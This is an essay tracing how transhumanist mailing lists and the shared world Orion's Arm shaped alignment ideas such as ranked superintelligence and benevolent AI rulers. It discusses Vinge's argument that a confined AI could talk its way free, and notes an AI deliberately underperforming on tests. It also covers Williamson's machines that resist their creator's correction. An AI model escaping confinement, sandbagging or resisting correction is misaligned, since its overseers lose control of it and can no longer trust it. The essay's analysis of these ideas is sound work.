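# How collaborative science fiction shaped the concepts of AI alignment

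## The writers, mailing lists and shared worlds

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their makers or users intend, or what is good. Part of the field deals with superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. Researchers who worry about such a system try to state a threat model, an explicit account of which AI could cause harm, by what steps and under what conditions. Several ideas in these accounts also appear in science fiction, where writers have ranked superhuman minds in levels and imagined whole galaxies under kindly machine rulers. It is hard to tell who borrowed from whom, because many of the researchers and writers read the same mailing lists in the 1990s and 2000s.

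Both groups also drew on older ideas, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom traces in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. "The Singularity" became the usual name for this change.

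Collaborative science fiction is fiction or worldbuilding by several authors in a shared setting, including wikis, forum role-play, fan fiction and group scenarios. Worldbuilding is the invention of a setting's history, technology and societies, whether or not anyone sets a story there. Most fan wikis catalogue a world from an existing film or series of novels. Orion's Arm, the largest setting discussed here, has no such source. A long-time reader calls it "a wiki without a franchise" in the essay *The Best of Orion's Arm*.

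### The Extropians and SL4 lists

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the current limits of the human body and mind. Its most important meeting place in the 1990s was the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Max More, who had moved from Britain to California, founded the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two set up the Extropy Institute in 1992. Fiction was part of the movement from the beginning. The Observer (1995), in a profile of More, listed science fiction among his teenage discoveries, along with anarchism, libertarianism and life extension.

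Bostrom remembers the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, as some of the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. He thought the quality of posts varied widely, but that the best were far ahead of anything in print on the implications of future technology. He was judging his own circle, but the names are impressive. The retrospective *A double feature on the extropians* adds Bostrom himself, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

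Sometimes list members treated a science fiction writer's idea as a thesis to examine. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Anyone could then join the debate on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Members also wrote fiction there, some of it making fun of themselves. In *The Adventures of a Transhumanist*, a parody of a text-based computer game, the player crosses a minefield to reach the pyramid of a "Singularity Research Institute" and finds a museum of the mailing list inside. The door rejects the password "towards ascension!", Sandberg's email sign-off.

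Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who later became one of the founders of alignment research, found all this too leisurely. When he launched his own list in April 1999, he called the Extropians list its parent and repeated three complaints about it: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he hoped to attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers". He classed the science fiction writers with webmasters as popularizers, who would learn alongside researchers how to give the public accurate information, and his plan did not include a role for novelists in supplying the ideas.

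Yudkowsky's second list, SL4, lasted longer. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four" and comes from Yudkowsky's scale ranking future technologies by how startling people find them. In the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, readers find their place by asking which level they can face with "calm acceptance"; the levels below should seem boring and those above flaky. Level four covers the Singularity and its aftermath, so the list's name also indicated what subscribers were expected to accept calmly. When Yudkowsky announced the list's first live chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), he described SL4 as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. The Extropy Institute lent the server for the chat. Yudkowsky and others had founded the Singularity Institute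 for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in July 2000.

### Orion's Arm

Reference works usually name four founders of Orion's Arm: M. Alan Kazlev, Donna Malcolm Hirsekorn, Bernd Helfert and Sandberg. In the project's own account, *The Early Years*, however, just two of them, Kazlev and Hirsekorn, opened the mailing list on 6 June 2000. Helfert, a graphic designer, joined at about the same time, and Sandberg arrived later that month.

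Kazlev had wanted to write a space opera, an interstellar adventure, that took known science seriously. But if a Singularity soon raises every mind beyond human understanding, nobody is left to have adventures. Vinge had dealt with the same problem in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* by altering the laws of physics so that no Singularity can happen in the plane of the galaxy. Kazlev did not know this, and instead imagined that some minds would become godlike while most of humanity carried on, much as microbes did after complex animals evolved. Kazlev was also tired of films like *The Terminator*, in which machines want only to exterminate people. The resulting setting is a galaxy ruled by godlike AIs, the archailects, in which humans still have a place.

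The planned novel never appeared. Kazlev thought that fans were often more imaginative than the scriptwriters of the shows they followed, so he invited them to build the setting instead. They first discussed how to cross interstellar space. Only three people were active in the discussion, and they rejected faster-than-light drives as a cliché and slower-than-light ships as too limiting. They settled on a network of wormholes, which Kazlev had suggested because he liked the AI-ruled, wormhole-linked civilization in Dan Simmons's novel *Hyperion*.

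Sandberg then contributed a great deal of material for about eighteen months. He wanted to keep a single original canon (the facts that every contributor must respect) and build on it, while Kazlev wanted to keep revising. Their compromise was the *Encyclopaedia Galactica*, a growing collection of entries that now makes up most of the project. Traffic on the list rose from 100–200 messages a month in 2000 to more than 1,000 in January 2002. That year Sandberg left for other projects, and Kazlev, partly influenced by a more pessimistic newcomer known as John B, moved the setting away from its friendly view of AI. Any account of what the contributors thought of machine rulers therefore has to specify a year. Even then, the setting may not reflect their views, since Orion's Arm's *Forum Culture* warns newcomers not to infer members' opinions from it.

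Orion's Arm's *Post material* sets out the current procedure for adding an entry. A new author posts an outline in a forum thread, other members raise problems, and the author writes a first draft and waits, preferably for a week, for objections. Numbered drafts follow until the group agrees that the piece is ready. Editors then finish and upload it, usually in a monthly batch. The author must defend the idea throughout this process. Scientific claims need at least one good reference. For a claim about society or psychology, the author must describe a plausible chain of historical events that starts from the setting's existing premises. Members will ignore authors who argue only that the idea is "cool", that they strongly believe in it, or who simply repeat themselves. The guidelines give the example of an ideological war between giant robots with laser swords, which would be rejected, although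 the same robots might be accepted as a sport that a rich habitat invents to use up spare manufacturing capacity.

This process resembles peer review, and for physics it partly is. For politics and minds, the reviewers check whether an entry follows from the premises of the setting, which already include ruling superintelligences. Their agreement on how such a ruler behaves suggests that the entry is coherent, but it is little evidence that a real AI would behave that way.

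### People who moved between fiction and research

Sandberg's career is the clearest link. After his Orion's Arm years he joined the Faculty of Philosophy at Oxford in 2006, according to the Foresight Institute's *Anders Sandberg*, and worked at the university's Future of Humanity Institute on unlikely but catastrophic risks, forecasting what future technologies could do, and the very long-range future. These subjects overlap heavily with what he had invented for Orion's Arm. But he had been writing about them on transhumanist lists before Orion's Arm existed, so his career alone cannot show that the fiction led to the research.

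Bostrom, who founded that institute, entered the same circles by a more academic route. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce started the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement more scholarly and less cultish. Bostrom wrote its founding *Transhumanist FAQ* with substantial contributions from Sandberg, More and others, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* later brought many of the lists' concerns to general readers.

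By late 2006 the old correspondents had regrouped on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, whose early contributors included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Finney and Sandberg. In 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there as the starting material for the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai, a veteran of these lists, told members of his own list in *everything-list and the Singularity* that Bostrom's institute sponsored LessWrong and Yudkowsky effectively owned it.

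One story of an idea passing between the lists and published fiction is specific enough to check. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) opens with lobsters whose nervous systems researchers have uploaded, that is, scanned and run as software. In *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity* (2020), an interview that Lydia Laurenson published without fact-checking, Sandberg told her, "I was on the email thread that led to Stross's lobsters!" He placed the thread in the late 1990s and remembered someone complaining about a strange week of news in which Europe was uniting without a dictator and people were uploading lobsters.

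In the essay *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross denied being an extropian but wrote that he had joined in the extropians' online discussions since the early 1990s. He was posting to the list in February 2001, for instance in *Re: The non-existence of posthumans*.

The dates fit less easily, though a lobster thread does survive. In *>H/TECH: Lobster uploads (!!)*, posted on 1 November 1999, Yudkowsky forwarded a press release about researchers in San Diego who had wired an electronic neuron into a group of 14 living neurons from a California spiny lobster. Yudkowsky exclaimed that they were "doing a Moravec Transfer on the lobster", meaning the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea of replacing a brain with machinery one neuron at a time. Sandberg replied the next day, in *Re: >H/TECH: Lobster uploads (!!)*, that he had thought the same when he heard about the work the year before.

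But Stross said in a 2026 Hacker News discussion that he wrote "Lobsters", the story that became the novel's opening, in 1998. If he is right, the 1999 thread came too late, and Sandberg must be remembering an earlier one, perhaps from when he first heard about the experiment. Stross's memory is imperfect too, since the same comment dates the story's publication to 2002, while the trade magazine Locus dates it to 2001. The list probably influenced the story, but nobody has produced the message that inspired it. If the San Diego work was the source, the idea began in a laboratory and reached Stross through the list.

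### Four tests of influence

An anecdote like this one needs breaking into parts before it can support a claim of influence. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Priority: which text came first?
2. Overlap: did the people involved know each other, or read the same things?
3. Acknowledgement: did the borrower name the source?
4. Structure: did the borrower take over the way the idea works, or only its name?

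Dates can disprove a claim that a story was the source of an idea, but they can't prove it. If the paperclip maximizer, the imagined AI that turns all available matter into paperclips, appeared in an email before it appeared in any story, no story is its source. Shared membership of a mailing list is weak evidence of influence, because almost everyone in this milieu was on a list with almost everyone else. Acknowledgements are stronger evidence, although people forget their debts and also hand out thanks freely. Orion's Arm's *Acknowledgements* range from Homer to George Lucas. Similarity of structure is the hardest evidence to judge and the most informative. Orion's Arm ranks minds in levels, each incomprehensible to those below. A research paper that also sorted AI systems into levels, but without the incomprehensibility, would be using the same word for a different idea.

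Even a claim that does well on all four may have competing explanations. Two texts may resemble each other because both drew on the same earlier work. The Orion's Arm contributors say the project would not exist without Vinge, and they credit the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem for much of their thinking about higher minds and Iain M. Banks for the idea of benign machine rule. Researchers read those writers too. A peculiarity that the later text shares with Orion's Arm but not with the earlier work would suggest direct influence.

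Writers also sometimes arrive at the same idea independently, as Kazlev did when he ran into Vinge's problem without having heard of it. Research sometimes influences fiction, too. The same acknowledgements include Bostrom, for the argument that people may be living in a computer simulation, and Yudkowsky, for "important papers on building a post-singularity ai".

Dates also need care, especially on a wiki. Each Orion's Arm article has a creation date in its notes, but Orion's Arm's *Contributing* includes an invitation to update old articles as the canon evolves, so the date shows only when some version of the entry first existed. A sentence in the current entry may have been written twenty years later, by someone who may have read *Superintelligence*. For example, the acknowledgements describe Bostrom as director of the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded in 2005, so that line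 cannot date from the project's early years. Archived copies of the site from 2002 and 2005 are safer evidence of what contributors had written by then.

Archived emails keep their original wording and timestamps, but some emails have been lost. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, an early subscriber, told Yudkowsky that the Extropians list had once been for paying members only, that members could not copy posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early posts. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Nextropians* (1999), compared the loss to the burning of an ancient library. Public copies of the archive begin in 1996, so an idea that first appears there in 1997 may be several years older, and the person who posted it may have been repeating someone else.

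## Ranking minds above the human level

The idea that superhuman minds come in ranks is easier to date than most ideas discussed on the mailing lists, because its main steps appeared in print. The first was Good's intelligence explosion, which has a single threshold, the human level, and his definition does not sort the machines above it into kinds. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought to cross this threshold, and he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning and memory.

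### Lem's zones of silence and Vinge's dog

Lem imagined further thresholds of intelligence above the human one. His *Golem XIV*, published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981, consists mostly of lectures by a superintelligent computer. Palm (2023) recounts in *GOLEMA XIV prognoza rozwoju ludzkiej cywilizacji a typologia osobliwości technologicznych* that the US military wanted Golem as its ultimate strategist, but the machine scorned the job and cared only about knowing more and rebuilding itself. Much of what it teaches is "toposophy", Lem's word for the study of the forms that intelligence can take.

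In Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, Golem explains the ranks by comparing a growing brain to a balloon being inflated. The human brain starts at zero, with animal brains below it. As the brain grows, its IQ climbs through 200, 300 and 400, until it enters a "zone of silence", like a balloon going into cloud. There its old way of working fails before a new one is ready. Evolution cannot carry a species through the zone, because animals that lose their abilities halfway die out, so a mind has to rebuild itself on a different plan. Golem did this by splitting in two, so that one part could rebuild the other. It left a rescue program running in case it got stuck, but realised only afterwards that the rescue could not have worked. Its predecessor, Golem XIII, did get stuck, and the engineers blamed its strange behaviour on a "schizophrenic defect".

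Golem does not know how many zones lie above it. Tests of mental growth work "only from the top down", because a mind can describe itself only with the means of its own level. Lem models this on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The analogy is loose, because the theorem is about what follows from fixed axioms and gives no reason to think that brains come in layers. Golem admits that it has no idea why the obstacles to growth bunch together into layers.

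Each zone also has more than one way through, and the way a mind takes may decide whether it can ever pass the next. Lem's scheme is therefore closer to a family tree than to a ladder. His example is the insects, which evolved external skeletons and have been producing new species at the same level ever since. It is hard to say how much of the scheme he believed. In *Lem's Opinion*, he compared the book to "a magnifying projector" that enlarged views which were generally his own, but he wanted readers to take Golem's parting from humanity with tongue in cheek.

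Vinge first ranked minds by where they live. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), fictional laws of physics divide the galaxy into regions called the Zones of Thought, and a ship's computers become less intelligent as it flies inward. Near the core, nothing can think. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where minds do not get much beyond the human level. Further out is the Beyond, which has cleverer machines and faster-than-light travel, and past that is the Transcend, where godlike Powers live.

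In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, published the following year, Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" was a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he could not say exactly what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The answer might change, he suggested, if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. This is close to Lem's claim that a mind cannot advance by growing without being rebuilt, although Vinge needed only one boundary to make the point. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that anyone guessing about life after the Singularity should think about the strong kind.

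### From doubling times to Jupiter brains

Yudkowsky's early essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) opens with a thought experiment about speed. He supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as capable as humans take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total, so on paper the speed becomes infinite. But Yudkowsky thought smartness mattered more than speed, and he described it by what a mind finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend at all, which restates Vinge's distinction in terms of understanding.

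The sum reaches infinity only if nothing physical stops the doubling. Sandberg examined the physical limits in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), a paper about "Jupiter brains", or computers the size of planets. A larger brain can hold more, but it has more trouble acting as one mind because signals take longer to cross it. One of his designs, Zeus, is a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 0.06 seconds to cross Zeus. If its parts think a million times faster than a person does, that delay is like nearly 17 hours for a person.

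Heat is another constraint, and Lem had already considered it. Golem warns that a twelfth-zone brain would need an ocean for cooling and that an eighteenth-zone brain would turn the continents to lava. Delay and heat both get steadily worse as the brain grows, without creating a threshold, and the designer has to trade size against speed.

### The Orion's Arm levels

Sandberg joined Orion's Arm the next year, and the setting's higher minds run on hardware of this sort. Kazlev set out the ranks in the Orion's Arm entry *Singularity Levels*, which first appeared on 31 December 2001 and which two other contributors later modified. Humans and AIs of roughly human ability are at S0. Above them are six S-levels, or toposophic levels, each reached through a singularity. In the table below, a "node" is a computer, and the largest nodes enclose a star.

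| Level | Typical hardware | Example of what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A 55 kg processor, 25 cm on a side | Solve problems in physics or economics that no human can |
| S2 | A four-tonne processor in a structure 50 m across | Break one problem down in several ways and find a different solution for each |
| S3 | A brain the size of a moon | Make crude wormholes |
| S4 | Several moon-sized or Jupiter-sized nodes | Make reactionless drives and better wormholes |
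| S5 | Jupiter-sized nodes, with some that enclose stars | Create universes that nobody can enter |
| S6 | Thousands of Jupiter-sized and star-enclosing nodes | Create universes that others can enter |

Minds at S4 and above are the archailects, and Orion's Arm's *Sixth Toposophic* puts the number at the top level at an estimated 34.

Fernando Pena D'Andrea's Orion's Arm primer, *Toposophic Levels and Mental Abilities*, describes how minds at different levels think. People at S0 attend consciously to one thing at a time, and they work out how they reached an idea only afterwards, sometimes wrongly. An S1 mind watches many of its thoughts at once, as they happen. An S2 mind arranges its thoughts in nested layers, and the outer layers inspect and rewrite the inner ones. An S3 mind looks like a collective from outside but has a definite personality, and it might be able to control an S2 mind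 without the S2 noticing. The descriptions stop at S4 because, as the S0 narrator explains, nobody below that level has a clear idea of what such a mind is.

That narrator is convenient because Orion's Arm has human writers, who cannot invent thoughts that no human could think. Vinge had noticed this difficulty in his own field, where writers of technically careful science fiction increasingly met "an opaque wall across the future". A rule that higher minds are incomprehensible lets writers include such minds in a story without depicting their thoughts. Because the rule solves a writing problem, it is weaker evidence about minds than it may seem to readers who encounter it as a law of the setting.

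The contributors call the levels barriers because, as in Lem, a mind needs new forms of thought as well as extra hardware to get through. In the primer, S1 minds think thousands of times faster than a human, S2 minds millions, S3 billions and S4 trillions. Speed therefore increases about a thousandfold at each level, with no sign of a barrier. Whatever makes S2 unintelligible to S1 must lie in the organisation of the mind, which the contributors can describe only by analogy.

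Todd Drashner's figures for raw computing, in Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Level and Brain Size*, climb more steeply. A human brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, an S1 brain about 16,000 times as many, an S2 brain 330,000 times as many as an S1, and an S3 brain 58 billion times as many as an S2. Some of the figures fit together well. A typical S3 brain is 4,000 kilometres across, so light takes 0.013 seconds to cross it, which would be about five months to a mind thinking a billion times faster than ours. It makes sense for such a mind to behave like a collective. The figures for speed and mass fit badly, because they give the S3 brain only about a sixteenth as many operations per kilogram as the human brain in the same list, though its support structure may account for some of that. The computing figures look like engineering, but contributors chose them to suit the setting and last revised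 them in 2020.

A being's rank is hard to check. To identify S0 minds, people in the setting use the Turing test, in which a judge decides from conversation whether the other party thinks like a person, but it sometimes fails. S1 minds struggle to tell whether another mind is truly S1, though higher minds can tell easily. Nobody at a lower level knows an archailect's exact rating, and archailects tend not to answer when asked. Ordinary scientists can observe an archailect's brain size and some of what it does, but they must take most of the rest on faith. Contributors recognized that such faith could lead to bad reasoning, and Orion's Arm lists an "Appeal to Toposophy" among logical fallacies, as a special case of the appeal to authority.

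The setting also has rival scales. One, described in Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Scales*, groups S1 and S2 into one rank, S3 and S4 into the next, and S5 and S6 into a third. If the barriers between levels were as clear as the difference between a liquid and a gas, the fictional scholars should agree on where to draw the lines. The main scale also allows fractions, such as S1.1 and S1.2, and Orion's Arm's *Toposophic Mindmaps* depicts ascension to a higher level as an S-shaped curve, which can be very steep but has no gap.

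Lem's branches mostly disappeared when his zones became numbered levels, though some contributors have put them back. *Maximum Toposophic Level* (Boese 2011) includes theorists who suspect that today's archailects have followed a dead-end path and that only new archailects, ascending in a different way, could go higher. In 2024, another contributor went further, adding a paragraph suggesting that two minds spread over millions of stars may differ so much that no shared rank would be useful.

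### Scales that researchers use

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides superintelligence into three forms instead of ranking it by level, as Orion's Arm does. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter, a difference Bostrom illustrates by comparing people with other animals. He argues that any of the three could in time build the other two, so none permanently outranks the rest.

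*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for measuring AI systems against people. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work. An "emerging" system is about equal to an unskilled person. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system is better than everyone. Each system is rated separately for narrow tasks and for general ability.

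The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, ranks AIs mostly by their ability to do AI research. The first level is a superhuman coder, which can do the work of an AI company's best engineer faster and more cheaply. The next levels are a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher, and finally an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the accompanying forecast, AI research at these four levels advances 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone, so a year's progress takes about ten weeks at the first level.

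These schemes rank Stockfish, a chess program no human can beat, in different ways. Morris and colleagues list it as superhuman narrow AI. It is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition because it plays only chess. It does not reach the first level in *AI 2027* because it doesn't write code. Orion's Arm would put it below S0, with insects and household robots, because it solves problems only within a fixed range.

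Of those four verdicts, only the one about chess involves a measurement. Chess ratings come from results, so a club player who cannot follow any of Stockfish's plans can still rank it by counting its wins, even though it plays far above the club player's level. Mathematics works similarly, since checking a proof is often much easier than finding it. Lem's top-down rule therefore fails wherever a weaker mind can recognise success. It is more convincing where success is hard to recognise. For example, an adviser may have good reasons for a recommendation on how to run a country, but the listener may be unable to judge it for decades.

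Language models are harder to place than Stockfish. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging" for general ability. Its successors are far better and now outperform specialists at some tasks. A general rating, however, needs an agreed set of tasks to average over, and *Levels of AGI* did not supply one. The multipliers in *AI 2027* are measurable in principle, but a company would have to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which nobody observes. Quality superintelligence has no unit of measurement. Orion's Arm has an advantage here because Drashner's page allows for minds that belong to one level in most respects but have engineered "spikes" of higher ability in particular areas, which a single overall rank would hide.

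### Who borrowed from whom

Lem's influence on Orion's Arm does well on all four tests. He published first, and the contributors read him, name him, and adopted both his word "toposophy" and the workings of his idea. In Orion's Arm's *Stanislaw Lem*, Sandberg recommended *Golem XIV* to fellow readers as "the dryest, most academic sf I have ever read" and linked Lem to toposophy. The acknowledgements of Orion's Arm credit Vinge with the levels themselves and explain that the contributors reinterpreted his Zones of Thought as true grades of mind. This changed the idea a good deal, because a mind in Vinge's novel loses its rank by moving to another zone. Orion's Arm also uses his term "the Beyond" as a name for level S3. A third source is the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, whose word "artilect", for a very advanced AI, inspired "archailect", according to the glossary of Orion's Arm.

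Lem's direct influence on AI researchers looks much weaker. The science writer Lee Billings met Yudkowsky at the 2007 Singularity Summit. In Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), he recalled that very few people at the summit knew Lem or his *Summa Technologiae*, a 1960s study of where technology and intelligence might lead. A complete English translation did not appear until 2013. Billings's account rests on conversations at one conference, but it suggests that if Lem's more peculiar ideas turned up in later research, they could plausibly have come through Orion's Arm and Sandberg.

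None of the research scales includes Lem's rule that only a higher mind can measure a lower one, or anything resembling a zone of silence. *Levels of AGI* stops at "better than every human", which is roughly where S1 begins. Its percentiles compare systems with people, a comparison that Orion's Arm treats as useless at higher levels. The ladder in *AI 2027* measures research speed, an idea that descends from Good's argument about machines that design machines. Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence are close to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. The ideas of Good and Vinge are enough to explain all three scales, so the presence of levels alone is not evidence that these works drew on Orion's Arm.

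Sandberg's Jupiter brains cannot have been borrowed from the setting either, because the paper containing his calculations appeared a year before the setting existed. He later wrote an academic classification of ideas about the Singularity, which Palm calls probably the most detailed there is. Sandberg puts Vinge's version under "prediction horizon", while Yudkowsky calls it an "event horizon" in his own classification. Both name Vinge as the origin of the claim that lower minds cannot foresee higher ones. Another Polish scholar, Karolina Owczarek, has since used Sandberg's categories to classify Golem, a character created by Lem, whose work Sandberg's circle had read.

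### Are there real thresholds?

Most of the argument for thresholds rests on comparisons with animals. Lem asks his audience to compare their horizons with those of lemurs and monkeys, Vinge uses a dog, and Bostrom makes a similar comparison. The argument has some force, since no dog will ever understand a mortgage, however long it lives. Human brains are built on much the same plan as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have science, so a modest change in a brain can evidently produce an enormous change in ability.

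Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed what follows from this in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He pointed out that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science, so we can learn little from them about what happens when someone improves a system for that purpose from the start. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one and put it to work. Christiano still expected change to be fast by ordinary standards, predicting that world economic output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. The disagreement depends on whether some crucial ability is nearly worthless until it is complete. If so, developers could work for years with little to show and then see a jump, a modern version of Lem's zone of silence.

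A jump does not guarantee incomprehensibility, which is a separate claim. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and memory, because the human mind is already universal in the way that a general-purpose computer is. On that view, only weak superhumanity is possible. The practical difference may be small, since a safety inspector could not use an explanation that takes ten thousand years to read. Palm argues more modestly that prediction should never become completely impossible so long as superhuman minds cannot change the laws of physics. For example, anyone can predict that Zeus will need 0.06 seconds to send a signal across itself.

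Minds above the human level might also never appear. In a scenario Vinge described, computer hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work. People are left with very powerful machines, but nothing ever "wakes up".

The assumption of sharp jumps adds a useful warning to a threat model: tests on one generation of AI may not carry over to the next, and the people in charge may be unable to judge what they have built. The archailects' silence about their own rank resembles an AI deliberately doing badly on a test, though that AI would only need to know that it was being tested, not be incomprehensible. The assumption also makes it easy to leave out how harm would happen. An account of harm has to specify what the system does and under what conditions, and "something beyond our understanding" does not identify what to guard against.

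Vinge's argument about confinement is better, and it assumes only weak superhumanity. Drexler had proposed that people could keep superhuman machines physically confined and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. He had little doubt that, within years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. An engineer can question every part of this argument, including how much faster the machine thinks, what it can send out, and whether anyone has to act on its advice before there is time to check it.

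## Benevolent AI rulers in fiction and in governance proposals

Vinge compared a confined AI to a prisoner who has to talk his way out of a house. Other writers imagined well-meaning machines that already run everything. That premise raises the questions of why the machines are good and what their subjects can do if they stop being good. A story can leave the answers vague and still work, but a proposal for a real AI ruler has to spell them out.

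### Three fictional rulers

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), Underhill, a small-town seller of household robots, loses his trade to the humanoids, a new kind of machine from the planet Wing IV. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and in practice guarding comes first. The humanoids stop people from driving or using sharp tools because people could hurt themselves. They fit houses with doors that only humanoids can open. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as the humanoids do. If someone remains unhappy, they can operate on that person's brain.

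Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented the humanoids. His discoveries in physics had led to a devastating war on his own planet, and he wanted servants that would prevent another. He distrusted people, so he built the humanoids to guard their directive against tampering, and they guard it against him as well. He tries and fails to destroy their central brain from a distance. The humanoids then remove what they describe as a brain tumour, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that the whole story was a delusion.

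Williamson's rulers behave as they do because they follow a rule that Sledge wrote. Alignment researchers would call the flaw in that rule outer misalignment, which means that an AI has been given the wrong goal. (CelestAI, the ruler in the later fan fiction *Friendship is Optimal*, has a similar flaw.) But Sledge made a worse mistake by making the rule impossible to change. If he had kept the power to edit it, he could have put "obey" ahead of "guard" as soon as he saw the trouble. He needed corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its operators. Williamson later traced the story to the atomic bomb, which had made him wonder where well-meant inventions might lead, and to a childhood in which people he loved had overprotected him.

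Iain M. Banks wrote about his machines much more favorably. His Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, describe a galactic society without money, compulsory work or written laws, in which superintelligent machines called Minds run the starships and artificial worlds. "A Few Notes on the Culture", an essay Banks published online in 1994, explains how the society governs itself. Anyone may propose a vote on anything, and every human or machine the result would affect has one vote. A supervising machine usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. The economy is planned, and Banks thought that good planning could be more productive and more moral than a market.

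Banks only partly explains why the Minds are kind. Older AIs design the new ones within broad limits. A Culture AI must want to live, want to experience and understand things, and enjoy its own thinking, but none of these traits would make it care about people. Banks argued that AIs might well agree to help their parent civilisation, though he conceded that real ones might want nothing to do with their creators. The novels assume that the AIs choose to help, which is reasonable for a writer interested in what people would do in a good society.

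The essay provides no procedure for dismissing a Mind, but citizens can move to another ship or world, or leave the Culture altogether, as whole factions do in the novels. Minds also put pressure on each other. In *Excession*, the other Minds shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. Shunning works only while most Minds are decent, so it cannot explain why they are decent.

Orion's Arm gives its rulers more power than Banks gave the Minds and explains their motives less. Many archailects tend vast empires. Orion's Arm's *Archailects* says the reason is "not always clear" and suggests several possible motives: an artistic purpose, whim or affection, a way to raise new archailects, something like gardening, or a motive that humans could not understand. A gardener may look after plants well for years and then decide to redesign the garden. Subjects who do not know why their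 ruler keeps them cannot predict what would make it stop.

Government by archailect, or "archailectocracy", usually works through a priesthood or some other hierarchy. Lesser superhuman minds rank below the archailect, followed by ordinary beings who act as its agents with its technology or advice, and then everyone else. In Orion's Arm, only a higher archailect has authority over an archailect. People meet their ruler through avatars, and the setting's scholars disagree about what an avatar reveals. Some consider it an authentic, scaled-down expression of the ruler. Others compare it to the instruments a scientist uses on microbes, from which the microbes can learn nothing about the scientist. The second view has the better case, at least as a warning for real systems, because a pleasant conversation with an AI is weak evidence of how it would use power.

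The entry first appeared in September 2002, the year the project began to turn away from its friendlier view of AI, and contributors revised it in 2016. It describes some archailects as capricious, and the setting has a separate word, "perversity", for a malignant superhuman mind. The contributors therefore recognized that a godlike ruler might be bad, but they gave its subjects no remedy.

### Plans for a machine in charge

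While Kazlev and Sandberg were inventing archailects, Yudkowsky was describing an AI ruler as something to build. In writings of 2000 and 2001 he set out the "Sysop scenario", named after the system operators of computer bulletin boards. A superintelligence would act as an operating system for all the matter in the human part of space. People could do what they liked with themselves and their own property, but an attempt to harm someone else without consent would fail, as a program fails when it tries to overwrite another user's file.

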